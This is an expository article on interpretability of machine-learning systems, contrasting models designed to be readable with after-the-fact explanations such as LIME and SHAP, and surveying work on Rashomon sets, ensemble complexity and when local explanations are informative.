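# Understanding large complex AI systems: designing for intelligibility and explaining after the fact

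## What it means to understand a large system

Interpretability research is the part of computer science that studies how people can understand what an AI system computes. These systems include search engines, social media feeds and large language models, which are the neural networks behind chatbots. Engineers set most of the numbers inside such a system by training rather than by hand. During training, a program adjusts the numbers until the system's outputs fit a large body of examples. The result may work very well without anyone knowing why. To make these systems understandable, researchers have tried building them from parts that a person can follow, or building them for performance and explaining them afterwards.

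Both remedies depend on some idea of what understanding is, and that idea varies with the person who asks. Suppose we ask why one particular shop's page comes third when someone types "bicycle repair shops" into a search engine.

### Three people asking

An engineer who maintains the search engine may have to change it, so when she asks why the third page ranked below the second, she wants numbers. A search engine computes signals, which are numbers about a page, or about a page and a query together, and a component called the ranker uses them to order pages. Notes of a call with a Google engineer, which the U.S. Department of Justice published, mention a tool that compares any two results signal by signal. Such a comparison would show her which signals put the third page below the second, but she would still have to predict how a fix would affect every other query.

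The shop's owner and customers get a more general explanation. Google tells them in its *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* (2025) that hundreds of factors determine relevance, that these can include the searcher's location, language and device, and that the same query returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. An owner whose page is missing from the results can read a short list of possible causes, such as irrelevant content, low quality, or instructions on the site that keep the page out. This helps explain why a page is missing, but not why it ranks third rather than second, and it gives the owner no grounds for contesting the ranking.

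An auditor is outside the company and usually cares about a pattern across many queries, such as whether the engine pushes down the pages of competing services. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia announced a Technical Committee to help enforce its antitrust judgment against Google. The judgment deals more with contracts and data sharing than with the order of search results, but the committee is in a typical auditor's position because it has to check the conduct of a company whose systems it did not build.

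It helps to call a system intelligible only when a specified person can use their understanding of it for a specified purpose, such as predicting its outputs, detecting errors, repairing it or contesting a decision. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) similarly define a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to an input will change the output, and can reliably alter that response.

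### From a weighted sum to a neural network

How hard a model is to understand depends first on what kind of model it is. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Weld and Bansal's example classifies a text as favourable or not based on its words. The model may have thousands of weights, but anyone can see what deleting one word would do by looking up that word's weight. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, in which each answer leads to either another question or a prediction.

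An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve, so an input can matter a lot in one range and hardly at all in another. For example, a hypothetical ranker might have three inputs: how well the page's title matches the query, how many sites link to the page, and how long ago its owner last updated it.

score = 1.0 + f₁(match) + f₂(links) + f₃(age)

Every page gets the constant 1.0, and training has fixed the shape of each curve f. Suppose a full match adds 2.0. A hundred linking sites add 0.9, and a thousand add only 1.2 because the curve flattens. An update last month adds 0.4, one a year ago adds nothing, and one three years ago subtracts 0.6.

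| Page | Constant | Match | Links | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 (full) | 0.9 (100 sites) | 0.4 (one month) | 4.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 (full) | 1.2 (1,000 sites) | 0.0 (one year) | 4.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.0 (full) | 1.2 (1,000 sites) | −0.6 (three years) | 3.6 |

Page C comes third because it is old. If its owner updates it, its score rises to 4.6 and it comes first. The engineer can redraw the age curve, and an auditor can use the same curve to see how the ranker treats old pages in general. Builders often add terms for pairs of inputs, so that links can count for more when the title matches. The number of possible pairs grows from three with three inputs to 44,850 with three hundred.

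A neural network does not have the separate curves. It consists of layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple fixed function to it and passes the result on. Every input can affect every later unit, and nothing in ordinary training makes a unit correspond to something people have a word for.

### The two routes

Weld and Bansal divided the ways of making AI intelligible into two branches. A builder can design for understanding by choosing a model whose own reasoning a person can read, like the additive ranker. Where only an inscrutable model performs well enough, someone can explain it after the fact by mapping it onto a simpler model. The literature calls this second approach "post-hoc" explanation. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler,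 2026) draws the same distinction between constraining a model's design and analysing an existing model. It treats interpretability as a choice by the modeller that usually makes the model less flexible.

A medical case that Weld and Bansal retell shows the appeal of designing for intelligibility. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 56 components to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One component lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. No doctor would believe that asthma protects against pneumonia, and the likely cause was that hospitals treat asthmatic patients quickly and aggressively. The model was highly accurate on test data, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Because the asthma component was separate from the others, a doctor could notice it and set it to zero.

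A neural network has no such term to inspect. LIME, one of the best-known after-the-fact methods, explains a single output. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on all of them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For the third-ranked page, the small model might show that age lowered the score. This is called a local explanation because it covers one output, not the whole system.

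The method works with whatever model performs best, but the small linear model did not rank the page. Weld and Bansal called this the central conundrum, asking how a user can know that the explanation captures the essence of the decision and hides nothing important. They proposed making explanations interactive, so that people can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. But a satisfied user may still have been misled, so researchers ask separately whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computes.

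Reproducing a system's outputs is not enough to understand how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, imagined a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin had worked with, so an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions by citing race, which the model never uses. A defendant given that explanation would contest the use of race instead of the factors the model used.

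### A test for design, and two finer terms

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as designed for understanding, rather than explained after the fact, if its readable parts belong to the computation that produces the output, so that modifying them directly changes the output. The invented ranker meets this criterion because redrawing the age curve reorders the pages. LIME's linear model does not, because changing its weights has no effect on the network's ranking.

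Both halves of the test are necessary. Every weight in a neural network helps compute the output, but nobody can read it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this to training, which optimises prediction without creating readable variables tied to it. On this view, methods applied after training may still succeed but are not guaranteed to. Some of these methods change a network's internal parts and measure the effect on the output. Gao and colleagues consider them more faithful than the other methods for a single behaviour, but hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

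The test is harder to apply to hybrid designs. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first estimates a list of named concepts, and a second part computes the output from those concepts alone. Because the list may leave out something useful, accuracy often falls, and some builders add a side channel of unnamed numbers to recover it. Gao and colleagues still class such a model as designed for understanding, with a partial loss of fidelity. Changing a concept still changes the output, but if most of the decision depends on the side channel, a person who reads the concepts understands little of how the model reached it.

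Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He called a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these definitions and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

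A model can have one of these properties without the other. The thousand-word model of favourable texts is decomposable, but few people would want to simulate it on a long document. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints needs only about twenty questions for any one input, so a person can reproduce a single output by hand without examining the whole tree. Lipton therefore argued that linear models and trees are not inherently intelligible, since a large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warned against interpreting individual parts too confidently. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age and infancy.

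### What a search engine adds

The ranker discussed so far is a single model, but a working search engine is a chain of models. The same court's earlier *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the Google case summarises the chain as retrieve, rank and display. No engine can download the web again for each query, so programs called crawlers download pages in advance. The engine analyses the pages and stores the results in an index, which in Google's case is a database on thousands of computers. When several pages have similar content, Google groups them and selects one to represent the group, so a page can be missing from the search results because Google selected a near-copy instead.

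The remaining steps trade speed against precision. According to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025), large modern systems almost universally retrieve a small set of candidates with a fast method and then apply a slower, more powerful model to that set alone. *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) gives the numbers for one modest pipeline:

1. **Index.** The builders translate a multilingual collection into English and index the translations.
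2. **Retrieve.** A formula called BM25, which scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight, selects 2,000 candidates.
3. **Rank.** A neural network turns the query and each candidate into a list of numbers. The pipeline orders the candidates by how closely their lists align with the query's and keeps 1,000.
4. **Re-rank.** A language model takes the query together with each of the top 20 documents and outputs a probability that the document is relevant. Those probabilities set the final order of the 20, and the other 980 stay where they were.

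In this pipeline, the language model's probability puts a page in third place, but the two earlier steps determined which pages it was ranked against. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that even sophisticated re-ranking cannot recover a relevant document that retrieval missed. An auditor with a perfectly faithful explanation of the last step would therefore still not know why a better page never appeared.

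Arguments about whether simple models can do complex work often fail to distinguish the complexity of the task, the model and the deployed system. The task here is to judge what answers any given query, in any language, and nobody has a short rule for that. The models in the pipeline range from BM25, which a person could work out by hand for one document, to a network with about four billion parameters. The deployed system combines these models with the index, the translations and the cut-offs at 2,000, 1,000 and 20.

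Simplicity at one of these levels does not guarantee simplicity at the next. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a cosmological simulation based on Newton's law of gravity. The law fits on one line, but the shapes of the galaxies that emerge can still be hard to explain. A model can also be more complicated than its task requires. Rudin cites a three-rule model that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs.

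Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend from those that are merely proprietary. She puts COMPAS in the proprietary group because its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company released it. An engineer inside a search company faces only complexity, while users and auditors face secrecy as well.

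### Interpretable models or performance first

Rudin wants builders to use interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Rudin denies that this must reduce accuracy. When the data consist of structured, meaningful inputs, Rudin argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and an analyst who can read a model can also find faults in the data and use them to build a more accurate model. Rudin grants that interpretable models take more computation and expert labour to build. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes banning black boxes when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

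Others put performance first. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reviews their case in medicine. They argue that doctors and patients already accept treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, and that a physician's own judgment is opaque to others and sometimes to the physician. The philosopher Alex London adds that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so accuracy should take priority when it conflicts with interpretability. Machine-learning researchers have also disagreed about this. At a 2017 debate at the NeurIPS conference that included Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, argued that interpretability is not necessary and that thorough testing matters more.

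Rudin's rule and London's argument conflict less often than their tone suggests. The rule applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one, which excludes the cases London objects to. In practice, Rudin and London disagree about how often interpretable models perform worse, and how large a performance gap would justify giving up a readable model.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures one such gap using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The researchers then built a predictor using only explanations of the black box from SHAP, a method that divides each output among the inputs, and it scored 0.895. On those data, a user who kept the black box gained some accuracy and could still learn nearly as much about the task from the explanations as from the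 additive model. However, the 0.895 measures how well the explanations predict the outcome, and they can do that without being faithful to the model they describe.

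## Theory of simple models on complex tasks

Rudin's preference for readable models is practical only if such models exist for the task and stay readable at the size the task needs. Lipton doubted that they stay readable. People may disagree about how long a person may reasonably take to work through a simulatable model, but he expected their answers to differ by only several orders of magnitude, because human patience and memory are so limited. Linear models, rule lists and decision trees can grow to any size, so on a task that needs enough inputs or questions, each will become too long to follow. A compact neural network may then be easier to follow.

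If a person needs five seconds to multiply an input by its weight and add the result to a running total, a linear model with 5,000 inputs would take them about seven hours for each output. A network with ten inputs and a single layer of three units has only 33 weights, so it would take about three minutes. However, each of the linear model's weights still has its own meaning. Builders can shorten the sum by engineering more informative inputs, but the weights may then lose that meaning. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models approached the performance of neural networks only with inputs that no longer had an intuitive meaning.

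### A large tree for a one-sentence rule

A model can be much larger than the rule it carries out. For example, a simple rule might check whether the number of yeses among ten yes/no inputs is odd. A decision tree that tests one input at a time must test all ten on every path, because any untested input could change the answer. Ten tests with two outcomes each lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints, or leaves. A tree that stops after nine or fewer tests on every path is no more accurate than a coin flip, because half of the input combinations that reach each leaf have an odd number of yeses and half have an even number.

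A single case is easy to trace through this tree, as it was with the million-endpoint tree in the previous section. Tracing one here takes ten steps, but a person could trace hundreds of cases without noticing that the tree tests for odd numbers.

A weighted sum cannot do this task at any size. With two inputs, the scores for yes-yes and no-no add up to the same total as the scores for yes-no and no-yes, because both pairs contain the same answers. The odd cases therefore cannot both score above a cut-off while the even cases both score below it. Replacing the weights with curves does not help. Adding terms for pairs of inputs also fails once there are more than two inputs, because of a similar cancellation.

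A small neural network can tell whether the number of yeses among the ten answers is odd. It has ten units that each count the yeses. The first switches on if there is at least one yes, the second if there are at least two, and so on up to ten. The output alternately adds and subtracts the units, starting by adding the first. Three yeses give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who knows what the units count can follow this network far more easily than the tree.

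The rule fits in one sentence because English has words for counting and for odd numbers. If the tree could test whether the total is odd, it would need only that test. How simple a model is therefore depends on the vocabulary available to it. Likewise, a model is linear only relative to a fixed set of inputs, as *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes.

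A richer vocabulary may just move the difficulty into the inputs. The invented ranker in the previous section has an easily read curve for how well a page's title matches the query. If a neural network computes that match, the curve shows an engineer how much the match counted but not why the title matched. This is why Lipton's notion of decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable.

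### Rudin's claim and the set of good models

Few practical tasks resemble the odd-or-even puzzle. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and cites a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models used only a few meaningful inputs.

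Rudin does not argue that nature is simple. The argument is about how many good models a dataset allows, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, worked it out formally. They start with a class F of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and find the lowest error that any of them achieves on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin θ of that minimum:

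Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ }

If the best tree is wrong in 20% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 21%. The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the set.

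If simple models are scattered at random among complex ones, a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. If a share r of all models is good, the probability that N simple models are all outside the set is about (1 − r)ᴺ. With 100,000 simple models, the chance that at least one is good exceeds 99% when r is 0.0053%. With 1,000 simple models, it exceeds 99% when r is 0.53%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so they also prove a theorem that does not rely on random sampling. It assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, and that models close to each other have similar errors. Each ball of radius δ that fits in the Rashomon set without overlapping another then contains at least one simple model, so a set with room for more balls is guaranteed more simple models.

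Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that this closeness is common, because shallow trees can usually approximate deeper ones. Their main example is a loan-default dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, on which a seven-leaf tree matched an eight-layer neural network at about 72% accuracy. In the odd-or-even task, by contrast, no smaller tree comes close to the full one.

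Semenova, Rudin and Parr also estimated the ratio for 38 datasets by sampling trees seven questions deep. Wherever the ratio was comparatively large, five algorithms performed within about five percentage points of each other. The researchers therefore suggest a quick test. If several algorithms do about equally well, it is probably worth searching for a simple model. The test can mislead, because the algorithms sometimes also performed similarly when the ratio was small. Even the large ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, and at that level the random-scatter calculation would need more than 10³⁹ simple models. The argument for simple models therefore depends on closeness and on the pattern in the experiments.

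A large set of good models also limits what anyone can learn about the world from one of them. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled a measure of how much revolving credit people were using. This raised the loss, a measure of error, by 23% for logistic regression but did not change it for an additive model that predicted about as well. Someone can learn from the additive model how it decides, but should not conclude that revolving credit is irrelevant to default.

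### The role of noise

Large Rashomon sets seem to be common. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows when making the prediction.

Noise narrows the differences between models. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 16%, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. Their error rates become 26% and 29.6%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.6. If the Rashomon set includes every model within five points of the best one, the weaker model now belongs to it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that random reversals like these cannot be expected to shrink the set, although they need not enlarge it, since there may be no model just outside the margin. They also found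 large Rashomon sets for some datasets with little noise.

Noise also affects which models analysts choose. Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe how noisy outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, which widens the gap between its error on training data and its error on new data. An analyst who tests the model on held-out cases notices the gap and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class are good, so it may well contain an even simpler one with similar performance.

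The evidence for this path is partly experimental and partly theoretical. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the standard procedure for choosing a decision tree's depth picked shallower trees. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the class of models became more complex, and the researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions. But they acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight bounds. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, by Boner, Chen and colleagues, examines how much simplification to expect at a given level of noise.

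A simple model may perform as well as a complex one even when the underlying process is complicated, because noise hides the complications. But in that case no model predicts very well. On the FICO data, the seven-leaf tree performs as well as the best black boxes and is still wrong about more than a quarter of the borrowers.

### Where the argument weakens

When a complicated rule produces the outcomes without noise, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Rudin and colleagues point out that this happens whenever someone tries to approximate a finished model. The target is the model's own output, which has no noise, so a simpler imitation will probably be less accurate. A bank might find a small decision tree that predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, but not one that reliably predicts the network's decisions. The Rashomon argument therefore gives little support to simple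 explanations after the fact.

Rudin's claim depends on meaningful inputs, which raw text and images lack. A single pixel has no meaning, and Rudin grants that it makes no sense to look for a model that uses only a few pixels. When most algorithms perform about equally well, as they do on tabular data, that is a sign of a large Rashomon set. This sign is usually missing for text and images, where specialised neural networks are the clear choice.

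Rudin's answer is to give the simple model different inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network scores how closely the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs, then adds up the scores. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones from which the researchers derived them. A person can follow the comparisons, but the network has learned what counts as similar, so much of the difficulty has moved into the scores it adds up.

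The theorems do not address open-ended tasks such as answering any question a user types, because they assume a single measure of error and an essay has no single correct label. One could apply them to predicting the next word, the task on which language models are first trained. That task is noisy, since many words can follow the same phrase, but the pressure to simplify weakens as the data grow. The noise term in the bound proved by Semenova, Chen and colleagues shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times more data reduces it to a tenth, all else being equal. A company that trains on trillions of words therefore has little reason to use a simpler class. The closeness condition is also hard to meet, because these papers identify no class of small, readable models that comes near a good language model.

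### Combining simple models

When one simple model is not accurate enough, builders often combine several into an ensemble. In a random forest, for example, many decision trees vote on the output. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harder combining models makes it for a computer to answer questions about a decision.

Their measure comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, and most researchers believe no fast method exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting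 solutions, are harder still. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any #P-complete problem.

| Question about one output | One tree | Several trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs alone guarantee it? | tractable | coNP-complete | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most d inputs reverse it? | tractable | NP-complete | tractable | NP-complete |
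| Do some d or fewer inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| If these inputs stay fixed, how often does it survive changes to the rest? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| How much of it does SHAP credit to one input? | tractable | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Theorem 4.3 shows that a single decision tree is strictly easier to explain than an ensemble of trees on all five questions, given the usual assumptions about complexity classes. For linear models, the theorem covers only the questions about guaranteeing or reversing an output. Counting and SHAP are already hard for one linear model, so they are in the same complexity class for one model as for several.

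This exception depends on the size of the weights. Suppose twenty yes/no inputs are each worth a whole number of points from zero to ten. There are about a million combinations of answers but at most 201 possible totals, so a program can add the inputs one at a time and count the ways to reach each total. With very large weights, there can be too many totals to track. Bassan and colleagues prove that counting and SHAP become manageable for one linear model when the running time may grow with the size of the weights. Both tasks remain hard for ensembles even then, so a single linear model is again easier to analyze than an ensemble.

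The questions about an ensemble stay hard even when every member has a small fixed size. With just two linear models, it is already hard to check a guarantee or find the smallest change that reverses an output. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. One linear model can test whether a selection adds up to at least the target and another whether it adds up to at most the target, so together they test for an exact match.

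Small ensembles of trees are easier to analyze. Choosing one leaf from each tree fixes the vote, so a program can work through the combinations. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred such trees have far too many. For a fixed number of trees, every question except the one about the smallest guarantee is tractable. Builders could also try to merge the ensemble into a single tree, since Rudin and colleagues note that a set of boosted trees always equals some deeper tree. But unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, no method can merge every ensemble quickly.

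On these grounds Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. A human reader might well prefer the shallow trees, since deep trees are among Lipton's examples of simple models that become hard to follow. Computational difficulty is only a proxy for human difficulty. A program can search the 1,024-leaf tree in an instant, but a person may never discover its rule. Someone who knows the rule can answer questions about the tree without searching it, because changing any single input always reverses the output. The proofs also describe the worst case as models grow, so good software may still explain a particular ensemble quickly. Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability from human understanding, which researchers have to measure in experiments with people.

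### When the environment changes

A simple model may also be the safer choice when conditions change after training. Lin and colleagues consider a model that learns in one setting, such as a hospital, and then has to make predictions in another. They split the best possible prediction in each setting into a linear part, which both settings share, and a nonlinear remainder. Call the remainder gₛ in the original setting and gₜ in the new one. An ideal flexible model brings gₛ with it, while an ideal linear model leaves it behind. In the new setting, their average squared errors differ by

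error(flexible) − error(linear) = average of gₛ² − 2 × average of gₛgₜ

The linear model is therefore better when the average of gₛgₜ is less than half the average of gₛ². Suppose a nonlinear pattern changes a group of patients' risk by ten points in the first hospital but by only four in the second. In the second hospital, the flexible model is then off by six points and the linear model by four. If the pattern changed their risk by seven points there, the flexible model would be off by three and the linear model by seven.

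Testing on held-out patients from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, because the pattern still works there. However, the result assumes that the linear part stays the same, so a linear model has no protection against a misleading linear relationship. For example, the asthma term in the pneumonia model would have failed in any hospital that treated asthmatic patients less aggressively.

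### Equations that still need shortening

A model may be completely open and still be too long to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) give the example of a loan-default model whose single equation multiplies 42 inputs together, each raised to its own power. They tried to turn such equations into something a customer or a regulator could use.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, with the exponents as weights. Dropping the inputs whose exponents are closest to zero therefore minimizes the largest possible change to the log-score. For the loan model, this left seven inputs. The researchers then simplified the model further by keeping only the direction of each input's effect, or by replacing the inputs with yes/no conditions. In one example, credit use, employment length and age have exponents of 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4. A scorecard gives 5 points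 for high credit use, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age, while a simpler tally gives one point for each.

Across four financial datasets, removing inputs made almost no difference. With further simplification, agreement with the original equation could fall faster than predictive performance. A large Rashomon set would explain this, since a short rule can predict well without reproducing the long one. Lumadjeng and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts how well a rule that keeps only the direction of each input's effect will preserve the original ranking. Under certain assumptions about the data, even when the two log-scores have a correlation of 0.9, about one pair of cases in seven changes order.

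Participants in a human assessment found the simpler forms easier to read, although their preferences varied with their professional background. This does not establish that they could predict the model's outputs. It also matters which version makes the decision. A lender that decides with the seven-input rule has a system designed to be understood, whereas one that decides with all 42 inputs and shows customers the short rule is explaining its decisions after the fact.

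## Theory of what explanations after the fact can reveal

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what a rejected loan applicant can safely conclude from the lender's after-the-fact explanation, beyond what the decision alone shows. They start from an informal conjecture that a decision function, the complete mapping from a model's inputs to its outputs, has useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple. If so, local explanations are least reliable for the complicated models that people most want to understand.

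### Four kinds of local explanation

A gradient explanation measures how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly from its current value. For a model with one input, this is the slope of its curve at that point. LIME's small linear model is a variant of this idea.

SHAP gives each input a share of the output. It fixes some of the applicant's inputs at their actual values, lets the rest vary as they do in the data, and averages the output. An input's share is the change in this average when SHAP also fixes that input, averaged over all the sets of other inputs that could already be fixed.

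An anchor is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments". Its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision, such as the same application with 5,000 more in income. Ideally it is the closest such input to the original, but practical programs search by rules of thumb and cannot guarantee finding it.

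### What an explanation rules out

Someone who receives a decision often knows something about the model in advance, for example that it is a decision tree. Let F be the class of all models that fit this knowledge, f the lender's actual model and x₀ the applicant's data. The decision narrows F to the first set below, and the explanation narrows it to the second:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

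F_explain = { g in F_predict : the explanation of f at x₀ is also correct for g }

Günther and colleagues call an explanation trivial if the two sets are the same. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but trivial.

An explanation can exclude a few models without being useful. A decision tree's output is constant between its cut-offs, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the cut-offs. An applicant with an income of 30,000 who learns that the gradient there is zero can exclude trees with a cut-off at exactly 30,000. But trees with a cut-off a fraction of a penny lower remain possible, and for any list of other applicants, one of those trees makes the same decisions as the excluded tree.

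An explanation is therefore defined as informative if, when some further cases are drawn at random, there is a positive probability that a model in F_predict gives them a combination of outputs that no model in F_explain can match. If the explanation is uninformative, every combination that was possible before it is still possible afterwards, however many cases the applicant considers.

This test is easy to pass. An explanation only has to restrict the model's outputs in a tiny region around the applicant, as long as other cases can fall there, so one that passes may still not be useful. If an explanation fails, it supports no certain conclusion about how the model treats anyone else. Whether it passes also depends on what the applicant already knew. For example, a linear model's output and gradient determine the whole function, but they add nothing for someone who already had the weights.

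### A slope with and without a bound

Suppose a model has one input, and at a certain point its output is 0.2 and its slope is 0.5. A straight line through that point reaches 0.7 one unit further on. The model's curve may bend away from the line, and the second derivative measures how quickly its slope changes. If the second derivative is never more than 0.1 in size, then at a distance d

|output − (0.2 + 0.5d)| ≤ ½ × 0.1 × d²

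The output is therefore within 0.05 of 0.7 at one unit away, and within 0.8 of 2.2 at four units away. At ten units the margin is 5, as large as the rise that the slope predicts, so the user can no longer be sure that the output has risen.

Without the bound, the output one unit away could be anything, because the curve can turn sharply just after the point. Limiting only the curve's steepness is not enough. If the slope is always less than 1 in size, the output one unit away must lie between −0.8 and 1.2, and learning the slope at the point does not narrow that range.

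Theorem 5.2 extends this to any number of inputs. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness, but they become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Without that second limit, gradients can be uninformative even for functions that stay extremely close to a straight line, because ripples too small to matter for the output can give the curve a misleading slope at any one point.

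### The same pattern in other methods

Günther and colleagues prove similar pairs of results for the other methods. In the table, a shallow tree is one whose depth has a known limit.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP | trees of any depth, and additive models whose curves are such trees | shallow trees |
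| Anchor with imperfect precision | trees of any depth | shallow trees |
| Anchor with perfect precision | none of the classes studied | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | trees of any depth, all continuous functions | shallow trees, and functions of limited steepness if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | none of the classes studied | trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

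The result for additive models is surprising because SHAP recovers exactly what each curve contributes to an output, relative to that curve's average. But a local explanation gives only one point on each curve, and if a curve can have any number of steps, it may jump right next to the applicant's value. The applicant then knows what an income of 30,000 contributed but nothing about what 30,100 would contribute. An engineer who can see the whole curve knows both.

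Shallow trees are different because they have few leaves. A tree three questions deep has at most eight, so it can give at most eight different outputs. Once enough known cases have fixed the output of every leaf, the tree can't also be made to fit an arbitrary explanation.

Perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals work even for complicated functions because they guarantee the decision throughout a region. If the approved application closest to a rejected one is at a distance of 5, the model rejects every application closer than that. However, according to Bassan and colleagues' results, a program can establish this guarantee efficiently for one decision tree but probably not for every large ensemble.

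### Asking until satisfied

Weld and Bansal proposed interactive explanations that would let users follow up on a model's decision. A user might ask why the model did not choose another answer, request more detail about a particular group, such as women over 50, or look up the training examples that most influenced the decision. They might also ask for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, or edit the input and run the model again.

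Günther and colleagues prove that if a single gradient, SHAP value or counterfactual is uninformative, any finite number of explanations of the same kind is too. A sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each explanation by adjusting its behaviour in an arbitrarily small part of the input space, which leaves its behaviour elsewhere unconstrained. For gradients, this is true of any finite set of distinct points, so choosing the points carefully does not help.

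Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one rule covers 300 of every 1,000 applicants, and the model approves 200 of them. A narrower rule covers 200 of the same 300, and the model approves 100 of those. The model must then approve all 100 applicants covered by only the first rule, so the two imperfect anchors combine into a perfect one.

Some of Weld and Bansal's follow-up questions also escape the theorem. When a user asks for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the answer is a closest counterfactual, provided that the program really finds the smallest change. Questions about influential training examples fall outside the theorem's framework. Editing the input gives the user a new prediction, whereas the theorem concerns only what explanations add to predictions. In one of Weld and Bansal's illustrations, a user worries that an image classifier recognises a fish by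 its background, so they erase the background and run the classifier again. This shows the user whether the prediction for that picture changes, however complicated the classifier is.

The theorem also covers only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone who has seen a thousand consistent explanations may reasonably think a very irregular model unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, so their result does not show how often a user satisfied by the explanations is wrong.

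### Attributions and what happens when an input changes

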